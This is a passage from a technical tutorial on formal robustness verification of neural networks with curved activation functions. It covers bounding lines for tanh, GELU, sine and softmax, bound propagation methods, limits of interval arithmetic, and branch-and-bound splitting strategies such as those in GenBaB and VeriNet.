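The best pair of lines would give the tightest bounds on the network's output. Paulsen and Wang (2022) point out in *LinSyn* that this measure involves every neuron at once and is impractical to compute. The usual substitute is the area between the lines, which Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024) also use in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*.

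The area under a straight line is the width of the interval times the line's height at the midpoint, so the sound upper line with the least area is the one that is lowest at the midpoint. If the curve is concave over the whole interval, this is the tangent at the midpoint, which Vertovec and colleagues use for tanh. On [−2, 2] the midpoint is 0, so the line with the least area is the sound upper line with the smallest intercept, which is the tangent at x = 0.77.

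But the same line is the loosest of the five at z = 2, where it allows an output of 1.362 although tanh never exceeds 1. If the rest of the network pushes z towards 2, a flatter line gives a better result. In the example network, the tangent at 1 has a larger area than the tangent at 0.77 but gives a tighter bound on y.

Experiments support this. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks*, compared several ways of measuring tightness one neuron at a time and found that each was better only on specific networks. In the best case, approximating the same curves with their own choice of lines raised the certified lower bound (the size of input change up to which a verifier can prove robustness) by 251%.

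CROWN, a method from *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018), chooses its lines adaptively for ReLU, tanh, sigmoid and arctan. According to the paper, this choice gives larger certified bounds than Fast-Lin, an earlier method that is a special case of CROWN. Two verifiers that propagate bounds in the same way can therefore give different results on the same tanh network because one uses DeepPoly's lines and the other uses CROWN's.

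### Tuning the tangent point

On [−2, 2], the tangent to tanh at any t from 0.77 to 2 is a sound upper line, so the verifier can search for the t that gives the best final bound instead of fixing t in advance.

Suppose a network subtracts z/2 from the neuron's output, as it could through a connection that skips a layer, and the verifier needs an upper bound on tanh(z) − z/2. Replacing tanh with its tangent at t gives a linear function of z, so its maximum over the interval is at z = −2 or z = 2. The resulting upper bound is 0.502 with the tangent at 1 and 0.362 with the tangent at 0.77, compared with 1.68 using DeepPoly's line.

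The search can use the derivative of the bound with respect to t. At t = 1 the derivative is about 1.9, so decreasing t lowers the bound. Moving to t = 0.95 lowers it from 0.502 to 0.404. The search ends at t ≈ 0.88, where the tangent has slope ½ and the bound is 0.266. The bound then equals the true maximum of tanh(z) − z/2, so tuning t removes all of the error here. In a larger network, some error usually remains.

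As long as the search keeps t at or above 0.77, every intermediate result is a valid bound, so the verifier can stop the search at any time. The slope a of a ReLU's lower line can be tuned in the same way. Shmuel and Katz's method leaves such parameters open and requires the bounds to hold for every value they can take, so the search can change how tight the bounds are but can't make them invalid.

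Even perfectly tuned lines can tighten the bounds only so far, because each pair describes one neuron in isolation. Researchers call this limit the convex relaxation barrier. To get past it, Shmuel and Katz add inequalities that involve several neurons at once, but only for a small selection of neurons, because such inequalities take a lot of computation. With this addition, the verifier Marabou solved 49% more queries in 17% less time on a set of digit-recognition networks, some of which included sigmoid or softmax.

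### GELU, sine, products and softmax

GELU is convex between −√2 and √2, so on [−1, 1] the upper line is the chord, z/2 + 0.341, and the lower line can be the tangent at zero, z/2. On a wider interval, a tangent drawn at a point in the convex region is a sound lower line if and only if it is at or below the curve at both endpoints, l and u. This follows from applying the tanh argument once on each side of the convex region.

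The line z/2 passes this test on every interval. GELU(z) − z/2 equals z·(Φ(z) − ½), and the two factors always have the same sign, so the product is never negative. The definition of GELU also needs care. Paulsen and Wang use a version built from tanh,

0.5z(1 + tanh[√(2/π)·(z + 0.044715z³)]),

which is close to z·Φ(z) but not equal to it. A line that only just clears one version may cut through the other, so the rule must match the function that the network actually computes.

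Between −π/2 and π/2, sine is S-shaped like tanh, so the same cases apply. Over longer intervals it oscillates, and when an interval spans many periods, an upper line must stay at or above every peak, so the constant 1 is close to the best choice.

A product of two varying quantities needs planes instead of lines. If x lies in [lₓ, uₓ] and y lies in [lᵧ, uᵧ], then x − lₓ and y − lᵧ are both at least 0, and so is their product. Multiplying out gives

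xy ≥ lᵧx + lₓy − lₓlᵧ.

Starting from (uₓ − x)(uᵧ − y) ≥ 0 gives another lower bound, and the two mixed products give two upper bounds. These four inequalities are called the McCormick relaxation, after a 1976 paper by Garth McCormick. Any weighted average of the two lower bounds is also a lower bound, and Vertovec and colleagues treat the weight as another adjustable number. They need to bound products because the properties they verify involve the network's slope as well as its output, and the chain rule expresses the slope as a product of one factor per layer. For the same reason, they also need bounding lines for the derivatives of sigmoid and tanh, which are bell-shaped curves whose curvature changes sign at about ±1.32 for sigmoid and ±0.66 for tanh.

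A verifier with rules for a few basic operations can bound a complicated function by breaking it into those operations, but this loses precision. Paulsen and Wang give the example of swish, z·sigmoid(z), on [−1.5, 5.5]. The tool auto_LiRPA first encloses the sigmoid between two lines and then bounds the product. The resulting lower line, −0.15z − 0.495, is −1.32 at z = 5.5, where swish is 5.48. The line z/2, which is a sound lower bound for swish for the same reason as for GELU, is 2.75 there. Precision is lost because the product step only partly accounts for the two factors' shared dependence on z.

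Softmax shows the same effect with plain intervals. If there are two scores, each in [−1, 1], the first output rises with its own score and falls with the other, so its minimum of 0.119 and maximum of 0.881 occur at opposite corners of the input region. A verifier that instead bounds the exponentials, their sum, the reciprocal of the sum, and the product in turn gets an upper bound of 3.69, even though a softmax output can never exceed 1.

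### Building the lines automatically

Deriving these rules by hand takes an expert, and until 2022 verifiers had hand-made lines for only a few functions. LinSyn was, to its authors' knowledge, the first method to produce tight lines for an arbitrary activation function from its definition alone. For a given function and interval, it works as follows:

1. It samples the function at points in the interval and uses a linear program to find the line with the least area that respects the samples.
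2. The curve may still cross the line between two samples, so a numerical search estimates how far the line has to shift.
3. The solver dReal, which can reason about functions such as exp and tanh, checks the inequality over the whole interval. If the check fails, LinSyn adjusts the line.

Only the last step has to be reliable, because it catches mistakes in the first two. Paulsen and Wang report output bounds that were often two to five times tighter than those of auto_LiRPA, the most general tool at the time. The method also works for functions of several variables, such as the products in recurrent networks. Computing each pair of lines typically takes less than a hundredth of a second, which is fast for a solver call. But computing them one after another for 10,000 neurons could take up to 100 seconds, and branch and bound has to recompute lines many times.

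LinSyn proves its lines for one interval at a time, whereas a rule like DeepPoly's is proved once for all intervals and then takes only a few arithmetic operations per neuron. *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters* (Gu, Singh and Singh, 2025) uses large language models to find such rules. A model generates a rule as a short program, a checker looks for errors in its form, and a second model tries to repair them. The solver Z3 then either proves the rule for every interval or returns a counterexample.

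If the rule fails, the system measures how far true outputs lie outside the claimed bounds at sampled points, and passes this score and the counterexample to the model for the next attempt. For the faulty tanh rule above, the violation at z = −2 on the interval [−2, 0.1] would be about 1.02. The score only guides the search, and acceptance depends on the proof, because a rule that scores zero on the samples could still be wrong elsewhere.

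Gu and colleagues mainly tested HardSigmoid, an S-shaped function made of three straight pieces: 0 up to z = −3, 1 from z = 3, and a sloping line in between. The ends of an interval can fall on these pieces in six ways, so bounding even this simple function takes some care. GPT-5 found a sound rule without counterexamples, and GPT-4o found one after several rounds of feedback. Gu and colleagues also prove that the search ends after finitely many steps if every step improves the score by a fixed minimum amount. A language model isn't guaranteed to achieve this, and in practice the system stops after a set number of attempts.

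The automatic proof doesn't cover the curved functions, where it would help most, because Z3 can't handle GELU, sigmoid or ELU in this setup. Gu and colleagues therefore checked the proposed rules for these functions by hand. Other verifiers still depend on hand-made rules. For their own verifier, Shmuel and Katz leave constructing lines automatically, as LinSyn does, to future work.

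## Carrying the bounds through the whole network

Once every neuron has an interval or a pair of lines, the verifier no longer needs the activation function. It carries the bounds through the weights and biases to the output, either as intervals or as linear formulas.

### Interval propagation

Suppose the inputs h₁, h₂, … of a neuron lie in the intervals [l₁, u₁], [l₂, u₂], …, and its pre-activation is z = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b. Where a weight is positive, z is largest when that input is largest. Where a weight is negative, z is largest when that input is smallest. If w⁺ stands for max(w, 0) and w⁻ for min(w, 0), the bounds on z are

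lower = Σ (wⱼ⁺lⱼ + wⱼ⁻uⱼ) + b,
upper = Σ (wⱼ⁺uⱼ + wⱼ⁻lⱼ) + b.

For z₂ = x₁ − x₂ in the example network, the upper bound is 1·1 + (−1)·(−1) = 2, and the lower bound is −2. The verifier then bounds the neuron's output and moves on to the next layer. *Specification-Guided Safety Verification for Feedforward Neural Networks* (Xiang, Tran and Johnson, 2018) gives this scheme for any activation function that never decreases. GELU needs an extra check at its turning point.

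In the example, interval propagation puts y between 0 and 4 for ReLU and between −1.93 and 1.93 for tanh. The true maximums are 2 for ReLU and 2·tanh(1), about 1.523, for tanh. The tanh output rises with x₁, so its maximum lies on the edge x₁ = 1, where z₁ and z₂ are both at least 0 and add up to 2. Tanh is concave for nonnegative inputs, so y is largest when z₁ and z₂ both equal 1.

The scheme works for so many activation functions because it bounds each neuron separately. *Abstract Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2020) discusses an interval method that instead merges neurons to shrink the network and gives the merged neuron intervals as weights. In the paper's example, two hidden neurons compute σ(x) and σ(−x), and the network outputs their sum and each value separately. Merging the two neurons is sound with ReLU. With a leaky ReLU of slope 0.5 and the input x = 1, the real outputs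 are 0.5, 1 and −0.5. The merged network can't produce these outputs, because its three outputs are all non-negative multiples of the same neuron and so can't have opposite signs.

### What intervals lose

Separate intervals for z₁ and z₂ don't capture the dependence created by their shared inputs. In the example, the intervals allow every point (z₁, z₂) in a 4-by-4 square, but the pairs that can actually occur form the diamond |z₁| + |z₂| ≤ 2, which has half the square's area.

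The loss can build up from layer to layer. Xiang and colleagues prove that the output interval can be no wider than the input box's width multiplied, for each layer, by the size of its weights and the steepest slope of its activation function. The size of a layer's weights can be measured by the largest sum of absolute weights entering any one neuron. If that sum is 2 in each of ten layers and no slope exceeds 1, intervals can grow by a factor of up to 1,024. Growth stays well below this worst case when tanh or sigmoid neurons flatten out. Halving the width of the input box also halves the limit on the output interval's width.

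Shared inputs also matter at the last step, when the verifier compares two scores. Albarghouthi gives an example with outputs 2 + s and 4 + s + t, where s and t each lie in [−1, 1]. As intervals, the outputs are [1, 3] and [2, 6], which overlap, so the comparison is inconclusive. Subtracting the first formula from the second cancels s and leaves 2 + t, which is at least 1, so the second output is always larger.

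### Back-substitution

Linear relaxations let the verifier keep formulas like these all the way through the network. Back-substitution starts at the output and works towards the inputs. To find an upper bound, the verifier proceeds as follows:

1. It writes the output as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs.
2. It replaces each of these outputs by a line in z: the neuron's upper line if the coefficient is positive, and its lower line if the coefficient is negative.
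3. It replaces each z by its weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and adds up the coefficients that belong to the same neuron. This step is exact.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until only the network's inputs remain.
5. It sets each input to the upper end of its range if its coefficient is positive, and to the lower end if it is negative.

For a lower bound, the choices in steps 2 and 5 are reversed. The lines for each layer depend on that layer's interval bounds, so the verifier must run the procedure for every hidden layer before it can bound the output.

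In the example, both hidden neurons enter y with coefficient 1. If both use the upper line Az + B, with A at least 0, then

y ≤ A(z₁ + z₂) + 2B = 2Ax₁ + 2B ≤ 2(A + B).

The input x₂ cancels here, but not in interval bounds, because they do not track the dependency between terms that share an input. For ReLU, the upper line is z/2 + 1 and the bound is 3, the same as the earlier linear program's.

For tanh, the bound depends on which line is used. A + B is the line's height at z = 1, so the best sound line is the one that is lowest there, the tangent at 1. It gives y ≤ 2·tanh(1), or about 1.523, which is the true maximum. The tangent through the left endpoint of the curve has the smallest area of the lines compared earlier, but it gives a looser bound of 1.56. DeepPoly's flatter line gives 1.79. A verifier that tunes its tangent points for this output would find the exact maximum without splitting.

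A network from Shmuel and Katz shows what happens with two hidden layers and negative weights. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ lie in [−1, 1], and its first hidden layer outputs three absolute values:

- a = |x₁ + 1|
- b = |2x₁ − 3x₂|
- c = |x₂|

The second layer computes ReLU(p) and ReLU(q), where p = a + b − c and q = 2 − a + b − 5c. The output is 26.1 − ReLU(p) − 3·ReLU(q), and the property to verify is that it is never negative.

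The earlier bounds put p in [−1, 7] and q in [−5, 7]. Both ReLUs have negative coefficients in the output, so a lower bound on the output needs their upper lines, ⅞(p + 1) and 7/12·(q + 5). Substituting them gives

output ≥ 16.475 − 0.875p − 1.75q = 12.975 + 0.875a − 2.625b + 9.625c.

The neuron a has a coefficient of −0.875 through p and +1.75 through q. The verifier adds these to get 0.875 before it chooses a line for a, so it never treats a as large in one place and small in another. Since a equals x₁ + 1 exactly, b is at most 5 and c is at least 0, the output is at least 0.725 + 0.875x₁. This bound falls to −0.15 at x₁ = −1, so the proof narrowly fails. Plain intervals give a looser lower bound of −1.9, and the true minimum is 12.1.

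Linear bounds aren't always tighter, though. In the same network, they give an upper bound of 40.1, while intervals give 26.1, which is exact. The linear bound is looser because the lower lines used for the two ReLUs have slope 1 and allow negative outputs, which a ReLU never produces. A verifier can compute both kinds of bounds and keep the larger lower bound and the smaller upper bound.

### Working forwards instead

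It takes less computation to start at the inputs and store, for each neuron, one lower and one upper formula in terms of the inputs. *Optimized Symbolic Interval Propagation for Neural Network Verification* (Kern, Kleine Büning and Sinz, 2022) illustrates this with the same two ReLU neurons as in the example, but subtracts ½ from the output. The formulas give an upper bound of 5/2, compared with 7/2 from intervals. Adding the ½ back gives the 3 and 4 above.

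In deeper networks, the forward method loses some dependencies between hidden neurons. Suppose h = ReLU(x) for x in [−1, 1], two neurons in the next layer both compute h + 1, and the output is the difference between them. The output is always 0. The forward method bounds the first neuron from above by x/2 + 3/2 and the second from below by 1, so its upper bound on the difference is 1. Back-substitution first writes the output in terms of h, where the coefficient is 1 − 1 = 0, so its upper bound is 0.

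Back-substitution takes longer than a forward pass, which goes through each layer once. Kern and colleagues point out that the number of back-substitution passes grows with the square of the number of layers. With ten hidden layers, the second layer's bounds require one substitution through an activation layer, the third layer's require two, and so on up to ten for the output, for a total of 55.

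Their own verifier, for ReLU networks with few inputs, takes an intermediate approach. It works forwards but gives each of some selected hidden neurons its own variable, so that occurrences of the same neuron can cancel. Too many new variables can make the result worse, because each one replaces terms in the inputs that could otherwise have cancelled.

### A limit on interval proofs

A developer could try to avoid loose intervals by training a network whose intervals stay tight. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) proves that this can't fully succeed, even for a network classifying just three points on a line.

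The network has to output a negative number for every input less than 1 away from −2 or 2, and a positive number for every input less than 1 away from 0. The function 1 − |x| does this, and a network with two ReLU neurons can compute it as 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). For x in [−r, r], interval arithmetic treats both neurons as able to output r at once and gives the range [1 − 2r, 1]. It therefore proves the sign around 0 only for r below ½, although the network is correct for every r below 1.

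By the theorem, interval arithmetic can't prove all the required signs for any ReLU network, whatever its size or layout. A correct network is positive just inside −1 and 1 and negative just outside, so by continuity it outputs 0 at both points. Mirman and colleagues show that whenever a network has the same output at two points, the range that interval arithmetic computes for some smaller interval strictly between them contains that output. The computed range for some interval inside (−1, 1) therefore contains 0, so interval arithmetic can't prove that the output is positive there.

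This rules out a proof that covers every radius below 1, but not a proof for a fixed radius such as 0.99. Mirman and colleagues also cite earlier results that networks suited to interval analysis can approximate continuous functions.

A stronger theorem for networks with one hidden layer does apply to a fixed radius α. The points are 2, 4, 6 and so on, and the network has to output −1 and 1 alternately. With ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more points, interval arithmetic cannot prove for any such ReLU network that the output has the right sign within α of every point. For α = ½, nine points are enough. Each change of direction in the output needs more neurons, and a ReLU neuron that switches on at some point along the line stays on for everything further in that direction. Near one end of the line, the slopes of many active neurons cancel in the real output, but interval arithmetic adds up the widths of their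 intervals.

Both proofs are for ReLU. Mirman and colleagues remark, without proof, that the theorems extend to any monotone bounded activation function, which would include sigmoid and tanh. They add that non-monotone functions such as the absolute value behave differently. The three-point example shows why. If a single neuron computes |x|, interval arithmetic gives [1 − r, 1], which is positive for every r below 1. GELU isn't monotone either, so the claimed extension doesn't cover it.

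Linear bounds also solve the three-point problem. On [−r, r], the two ReLU neurons have upper bounds (x + r)/2 and (−x + r)/2. These sum to r, so the output is at least 1 − r. The theorem therefore limits interval bounds, not bound propagation in general.

Mirman and colleagues offer their results as an explanation for the gap between standard accuracy and provably robust accuracy. On the image benchmark CIFAR-10, the best networks of the time classified over 95% of images correctly, but the highest share classified correctly with a proof of robustness was 60.5%. The explanation is incomplete at best, because the three-point theorem concerns proofs that extend all the way to the decision boundary, while benchmarks use input changes of a fixed and usually small size.

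### Zonotopes, and what precision costs

A zonotope is a set representation between intervals and general linear bounds. It describes each value as a centre plus multiples of shared symbols ε₁, ε₂, …, each ranging over [−1, 1]. Values that share a symbol vary together, so sums and differences stay exact. In the example, x₁ = ε₁ and x₂ = ε₂, so z₁ = ε₁ + ε₂ and z₂ = ε₁ − ε₂.

At an activation function, a zonotope needs an upper and a lower line with the same slope. A new symbol records where the output lies between them. For ReLU, Albarghouthi uses the slope u/(u − l). On [−2, 2], the lines are z/2 and z/2 + 1, so the two outputs are

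½ + ½ε₁ + ½ε₂ + ½ε₃ and ½ + ½ε₁ − ½ε₂ + ½ε₄.

Their sum is 1 + ε₁ + ½ε₃ + ½ε₄, which ranges from −1 to 3. The upper bound is as good as before, but the lower bound is worse than the 0 that intervals give, because the line z/2 goes below zero. Using parallel lines does not loosen the bounds for tanh on [−2, 2], since the tangents at 1 and −1 already have the same slope.

| Method | Range of y, ReLU | Range of y, tanh | Work |
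|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0 to 4 | −1.93 to 1.93 | One pass with two numbers per neuron |
| Zonotopes | −1 to 3 | −1.523 to 1.523 | One pass, but every unstable neuron adds a symbol |
| Linear bounds with back-substitution | 0 to 3 | −1.523 to 1.523 | Passes grow with the square of the number of layers |
| True range | 0 to 2 | −1.523 to 1.523 | |

The tanh figures for zonotopes and linear bounds use the tangents at 1 and −1, and the ReLU figure for linear bounds uses the lower line 0. General polyhedra, which can have any number of flat faces, are more precise still. With them, a verifier can keep both lower lines of a ReLU, 0 and z, and add more lines around a sigmoid. But computing each bound then requires solving a linear program, while the other methods need only a sum.

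### Bounding several neurons together

None of these methods gets a bound below 3 for the ReLU example, because of the convex relaxation barrier. No upper line is better than z/2 + 1, which is the top edge of the smallest convex region around ReLU's graph on [−2, 2]. The tanh version is easier to bound in this example, even though tanh is curved. The tangent at 1 touches the curve where the maximum occurs, so the barrier doesn't loosen the bound.

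The ReLU example also shows how a joint inequality, or multi-neuron relaxation, gets past the barrier. Added together, the two upper lines say that

(ReLU(z₁) − z₁/2) + (ReLU(z₂) − z₂/2) ≤ 2.

But ReLU(z) − z/2 equals |z|/2, and |z₁| + |z₂| is at most 2 on the diamond of possible pairs, so the right-hand side can be 1 instead of 2. This joint inequality gives y ≤ x₁ + 1, which is at most 2, the true maximum.

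Shmuel and Katz find such constants by splitting on a few neurons. They bound the left-hand side for every combination of phases and keep the loosest bound. In the example, the left-hand side is x₁, x₂, −x₂ or −x₁, depending on the phases, and each is at most 1. The resulting inequality holds for the whole input set, so the verifier can use it without splitting into those cases again. For curved activation functions, the method divides a neuron's interval into pieces instead of using phases.

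The same idea completes the proof that failed because the lower bound on the output was −0.15. The upper lines for p and q allow ReLU(p) − ⅞p to reach 0.875 and ReLU(q) − 7/12·q to reach 2.917, a total of 3.79. The joint inequality limits this total to 3.54, which raises the lower bound on the output by 0.25, to 0.1, and proves the property.

The number of candidate inequalities grows quickly with group size. For each choice of upper or lower lines, Shmuel and Katz count 4 for two neurons, 20 for three and 72 for four, so they use groups of two or three. They also compared their method, which treats only a few selected neurons jointly, with a version that covers nearly all neurons. The table shows how many robustness queries the verifier Marabou solved within 235 minutes each.

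| Networks | Queries | DeepPoly, one neuron at a time | A few neurons jointly | Nearly all neurons jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piecewise linear (four networks) | 272 | 174 | 245 | 40 |
| ReLU with products and softmax | 36 | 10 | 29 | 36 |
| Leaky ReLU with sigmoid | 36 | 18 | 27 | 18 |
| Total | 344 | 202 | 301 | 94 |

Treating nearly all neurons jointly solved every query on the network with products and softmax, but took 6,485 seconds on average, compared with 54 for the selective method. On most of the piecewise-linear networks, the same approach solved no queries before time ran out. The selective method solved 301 queries, but only 273 when the neurons were picked at random.

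The extra inequalities add a fixed amount of computation, so DeepPoly alone was faster on many easy queries. All six networks classify handwritten digits and have between 280 and 800 hidden neurons, so the results are little evidence about larger networks.

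## Splitting an interval when there is no on/off point

When bound propagation leaves a property undecided, the verifier has to split the problem. It can split a curved activation function's input interval [l, u] at any point p strictly between l and u, even though the function has no corner. One subproblem restricts the neuron's input to [l, p] and the other to [p, u]. As with phase splitting, proving both subproblems proves the original. For each subproblem, the verifier redraws the neuron's two lines over the shorter interval and propagates the bounds again. Splitting a ReLU by phase is the special case p = 0.

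### One neuron on [−2, 2]

A split is useful to the extent that it reduces the area between a neuron's upper and lower bounding lines. For a ReLU on [−2, 2], the area between the lines z/2 + 1 and 0 is 4, and splitting at z = 0 reduces it to 0.

For tanh on [−2, 2], the upper and lower lines that enclose the least area are the tangents at 0.77 and −0.77. They are parallel, with a vertical gap of about 0.4 over a width of 4, so the area between them is 1.59. After a split at 0, the best upper line on [0, 2] is the tangent at 1 and the best lower line is the chord, with an area of 0.56 between them. The left half is a mirror image, so the total is 1.12, and the split removes less than a third of the original area.

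The next split reduces the area more than the previous one. Cutting [0, 2] at 1 lowers the area from 0.56 to 0.12, with 0.08 on [0, 1] and 0.04 on [1, 2]. The table shows the results of further splits into pieces of equal width.

| Pieces | Area for ReLU | Area for tanh |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1.59 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.12 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.06 |

On a short interval of width w, the tangent at the midpoint lies above the chord by roughly c·w²/8, where c is the size of the curve's second derivative there. The area between them is this gap times w, so halving the interval gives two pieces with an eighth of the area each, or a quarter in total, which roughly matches the last two rows. The area reaches 0 only if the curve is straight over the whole interval, and tanh is not straight on any interval. The verifier may therefore split the same tanh neuron many times, while a ReLU neuron needs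 at most one split on any path through the search tree.

### A proof in three cases

In the tanh version of the example network, the output y never exceeds 1.523. Suppose the property is y ≤ 1.55 and the verifier always uses the lines with the least area. (A verifier that tunes its tangent points wouldn't need to split here at all.) Without splitting, the bound is 1.561, which just fails. Splitting z₁ at 0 gives two cases:

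- z₁ ≤ 0. The upper line for the first neuron is now the chord 0.482z₁, and the second neuron keeps its old line, 0.582z₂ + 0.199. Together they give y ≤ 1.36, which proves this case.
- z₁ ≥ 0. The upper line for the first neuron is now the tangent at 1, 0.420z₁ + 0.342. The bound is y ≤ 1.70, which is worse than before the split.

The second bound got worse because the two neurons' lines no longer have the same slope, so x₂ no longer cancels. Adding the constraint z₁ ≥ 0 doesn't help, since the worst corner, (1, −1), satisfies it. Splitting z₂ at 0 as well fixes this. If z₂ ≥ 0, both neurons use the tangent at 1, x₂ cancels again, and the bound is 1.523. If z₂ ≤ 0, the bound is 1.31.

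A bound can loosen after a split and still be correct. The old lines remain valid on the shorter interval, so a verifier can keep whichever bound is better. ReLU networks have the same problem when the rule for choosing lines depends on the interval. Davis and colleagues found that CROWN's bounds can become looser when a neuron's interval becomes tighter, so they left one of their techniques out of their α,β-CROWN experiments.

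### Earlier verifiers that refine curves

Researchers were refining approximations of curves step by step before the current verifiers existed. In 2010 Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella covered the sigmoid with boxes, much as Albarghouthi's encoding does, and made the boxes finer whenever a solver returned a spurious counterexample. This method is called counterexample-guided abstraction refinement.

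In the example, a linear program using the least-area lines might return the input (1, 0) as a violation of y ≤ 1.55. Both pre-activations are 1 at that input, and the lines allow each neuron to output 0.781. The real neurons output 0.762, so the violation is spurious and the upper line is too loose at z = 1. Adding the tangent at 1 as a second upper line for each neuron lowers the upper bound on y to 1.523, which proves y ≤ 1.55 here without a split.

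Ten years later, Henriksen and Lomuscio, in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Adaptive Refinement and Adversarial Search*, wrote that the refinement methods they knew of for sigmoid and tanh did not scale to large networks. Their own verifier, VeriNet, combines linear bounds with case splitting:

1. It computes linear formulas for the outputs in terms of the inputs.
2. It asks a linear programming solver for an input that breaks the property according to these formulas. If none exists, the subproblem is proved.
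3. Otherwise it runs the solver's candidate through the real network. If the candidate is spurious, VeriNet uses it as the starting point of a gradient search for a real counterexample.
4. If the search fails, VeriNet splits a neuron and starts again in both branches.

Henriksen and Lomuscio prove that the method is sound for ReLU, sigmoid and tanh. Their completeness proof covers only ReLU, because it relies on every split making a neuron exactly linear. On sigmoid and tanh networks with 3,000 hidden neurons, VeriNet proved noticeably more cases than DeepPoly. Henriksen and Lomuscio attribute this mainly to their lines, which have the least area for each interval, so the experiment gives little evidence about the value of splitting.

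Haoze Wu and colleagues returned to counterexample-guided refinement in 2022, with a version for sigmoid networks in the verifier Marabou. Both this version and VeriNet handle only S-shaped functions, and VeriNet also depends on a commercial linear programming solver.

GenBaB, by Shi and colleagues, dropped both restrictions. It computes bounds by linear bound propagation on a graphics processor, and it can split the input of any non-linear operation, including sine, GELU, products and division. It is now part of α,β-CROWN.

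### Which neuron to split

Most splits barely change the output bound, so the choice of neuron matters. Verifiers choose using a score that is faster to compute than the bounds themselves, because with thousands of neurons it would take far too long to compute the bounds for every possible split and keep the best one.

VeriNet uses its bound propagation to score each hidden neuron by how far each output bound would move if the neuron followed its upper line instead of its lower one. A neuron scores highly if this movement lowers the bound on the correct class or raises the bounds on rival classes. VeriNet counts the effect on the correct class once for each rival it has not yet ruled out, because raising the correct class's bound helps rule out all of them.

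GenBaB estimates the new output bound directly, with a method called bound propagation with shortcuts (BBPS). During the first pass through the network, it stores a lower and an upper linear formula, in terms of the inputs, for every neuron it might later split. To score a candidate split, it then does the following for each branch:

1. It redraws the lines for the activation function on the shorter interval.
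2. It carries the output's formula back as far as the neuron's pre-activation z, which leaves a multiple of z plus a constant.
3. It replaces z with the stored formula, which leads straight to the inputs and skips all the layers in between.
4. It evaluates the result over the input box.

The second step is quick because GenBaB changes only the split neuron's interval, so it can reuse stored results for the later layers. The third step makes the score an estimate because the stored formula predates the split and treats the neuron separately from the others in its layer.

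BaBSR, an older score designed for ReLU, stops before it reaches the inputs and leaves out the terms that still depend on earlier neurons. This makes little difference on a ReLU network. In a test on 1,000 images, Shi and colleagues proved 45.6% of cases with BaBSR and 46.0% with BBPS. Adding a second, ReLU-specific score as a fallback brought both to 46.2%. The fallback uses the height of the upper line to estimate how much a split will gain, but that height isn't a reliable guide for curves in general.

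Other verifiers spend more time on each choice. Filtered smart branching (FSB), the default for ReLU in α,β-CROWN, uses BaBSR to shortlist neurons and then computes actual bounds for them. Davis and colleagues treat this as looking one step ahead, and their method looks two steps ahead near the top of the search tree, where a poor choice does the most harm. Looking two steps ahead made α,β-CROWN's search 15 to 24% faster on image networks but hardly changed the number of properties proved. *Learning to Split* (2025) trains the selection rule by reinforcement learning. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) aims to pick the neuron whose split most reduces the error introduced by the lines. The last three methods were developed for ReLU networks, so they choose which neuron to split but not where to split it.

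### Where to cut

The simplest rule is to cut in the middle of the interval. VeriNet instead cuts S-shaped functions where the output is halfway between its values at l and u. GenBaB looks for the point that leaves the least area between the lines on the two sides together. Shi and colleagues call this area the tightness loss:

P(l, u, p) = ∫ from l to p of (upper₁ − lower₁) dz + ∫ from p to u of (upper₂ − lower₂) dz.

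Here upper₁ and lower₁ are the lines on [l, p], and upper₂ and lower₂ are the lines on [p, u]. All four depend on p.

For tanh on [−2, 2], all three rules choose 0. Cutting at 1 instead would raise the loss only from 1.12 to 1.15. On [0, 2] the rules give different points. Cutting at the midpoint, p = 1, gives a loss of 0.124, and cutting at the best point, near 0.9, gives 0.118. VeriNet's rule cuts at 0.53, where tanh has completed half its rise over the interval, and the loss there is 0.198.

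For sine, the middle can be a poor choice. Shi and colleagues give the example of [−2, 3], where the middle is 0.5 but their method cuts at 1.52, near the peak of the curve. The area between the least-area lines is 5.26 before the split, 2.85 after a cut in the middle and 1.79 after a cut at 1.52.

Searching for the best p at every split would slow the verifier down, so GenBaB does it in advance. For possible intervals within [−5, 5], it finds the best cut by trying points 0.01 apart and stores the results in a lookup table. During verification, it uses the entry for the closest stored interval, or tries the middle if the table has no valid entry. Building the table took 49 seconds for a sigmoid network, 82 seconds for a GELU network and about 12 minutes for a vision transformer, and the table can be reused for every property of the same network. Tables for functions of one variable take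 up 4 megabytes. Products involve two intervals, so GenBaB uses a coarser step of 0.1, but the table still takes up 800 megabytes.

A bad entry in this table can waste time but, unlike a bad bounding line, can't make a proof unsound, because splitting at any p inside the interval gives two pieces that cover the whole interval.

The same loss works for operations with several inputs, with a volume in place of the area. If the two factors of a product have intervals of widths a and b, the volume between the best lower and upper planes is a²b²/2, so halving either interval halves the total volume over the two resulting pieces. One quantity can also feed several operations. In an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, the memory value goes into both a tanh and a multiplication. GenBaB splits the interval of the value itself, which tightens the bounds on both operations, and chooses p to minimize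 the sum of their losses.

As with the choice of lines, the cut with the least area isn't always the best one for the final output.

### When to stop

GenBaB keeps a pool of open subproblems. It repeatedly takes out a batch, splits one neuron in each subproblem, and computes bounds for the resulting subproblems. Any that the bounds don't prove go back into the pool. The property is proven once the pool is empty.

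With curved functions, nothing guarantees this, even for a true property, so the search needs a time limit. VeriNet can also stop with the result "underflow", which means it reached the limits of floating-point precision before finding an answer. The property remains undecided after either a timeout or an underflow.

As the area between a neuron's lines shrinks, splitting that neuron again gains less, and its score falls below those of other neurons. The verifier therefore doesn't need a rule for when a neuron's interval is narrow enough.

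### How much splitting helps

For their main experiment, Shi and colleagues trained twelve networks on CIFAR-10 with sigmoid, tanh, sine or GELU activations. They tried to verify that no change of up to 1/255 per pixel alters the classification. They removed the images that plain CROWN could already verify and those for which an attack found a counterexample, then kept up to 100 images per network, with a limit of 300 seconds per image. Because of this selection, the results show how the methods compare on hard cases but are weak evidence of how often verification succeeds overall.

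The table gives the number of properties proved. A 4×100 network has four layers of 100 neurons.

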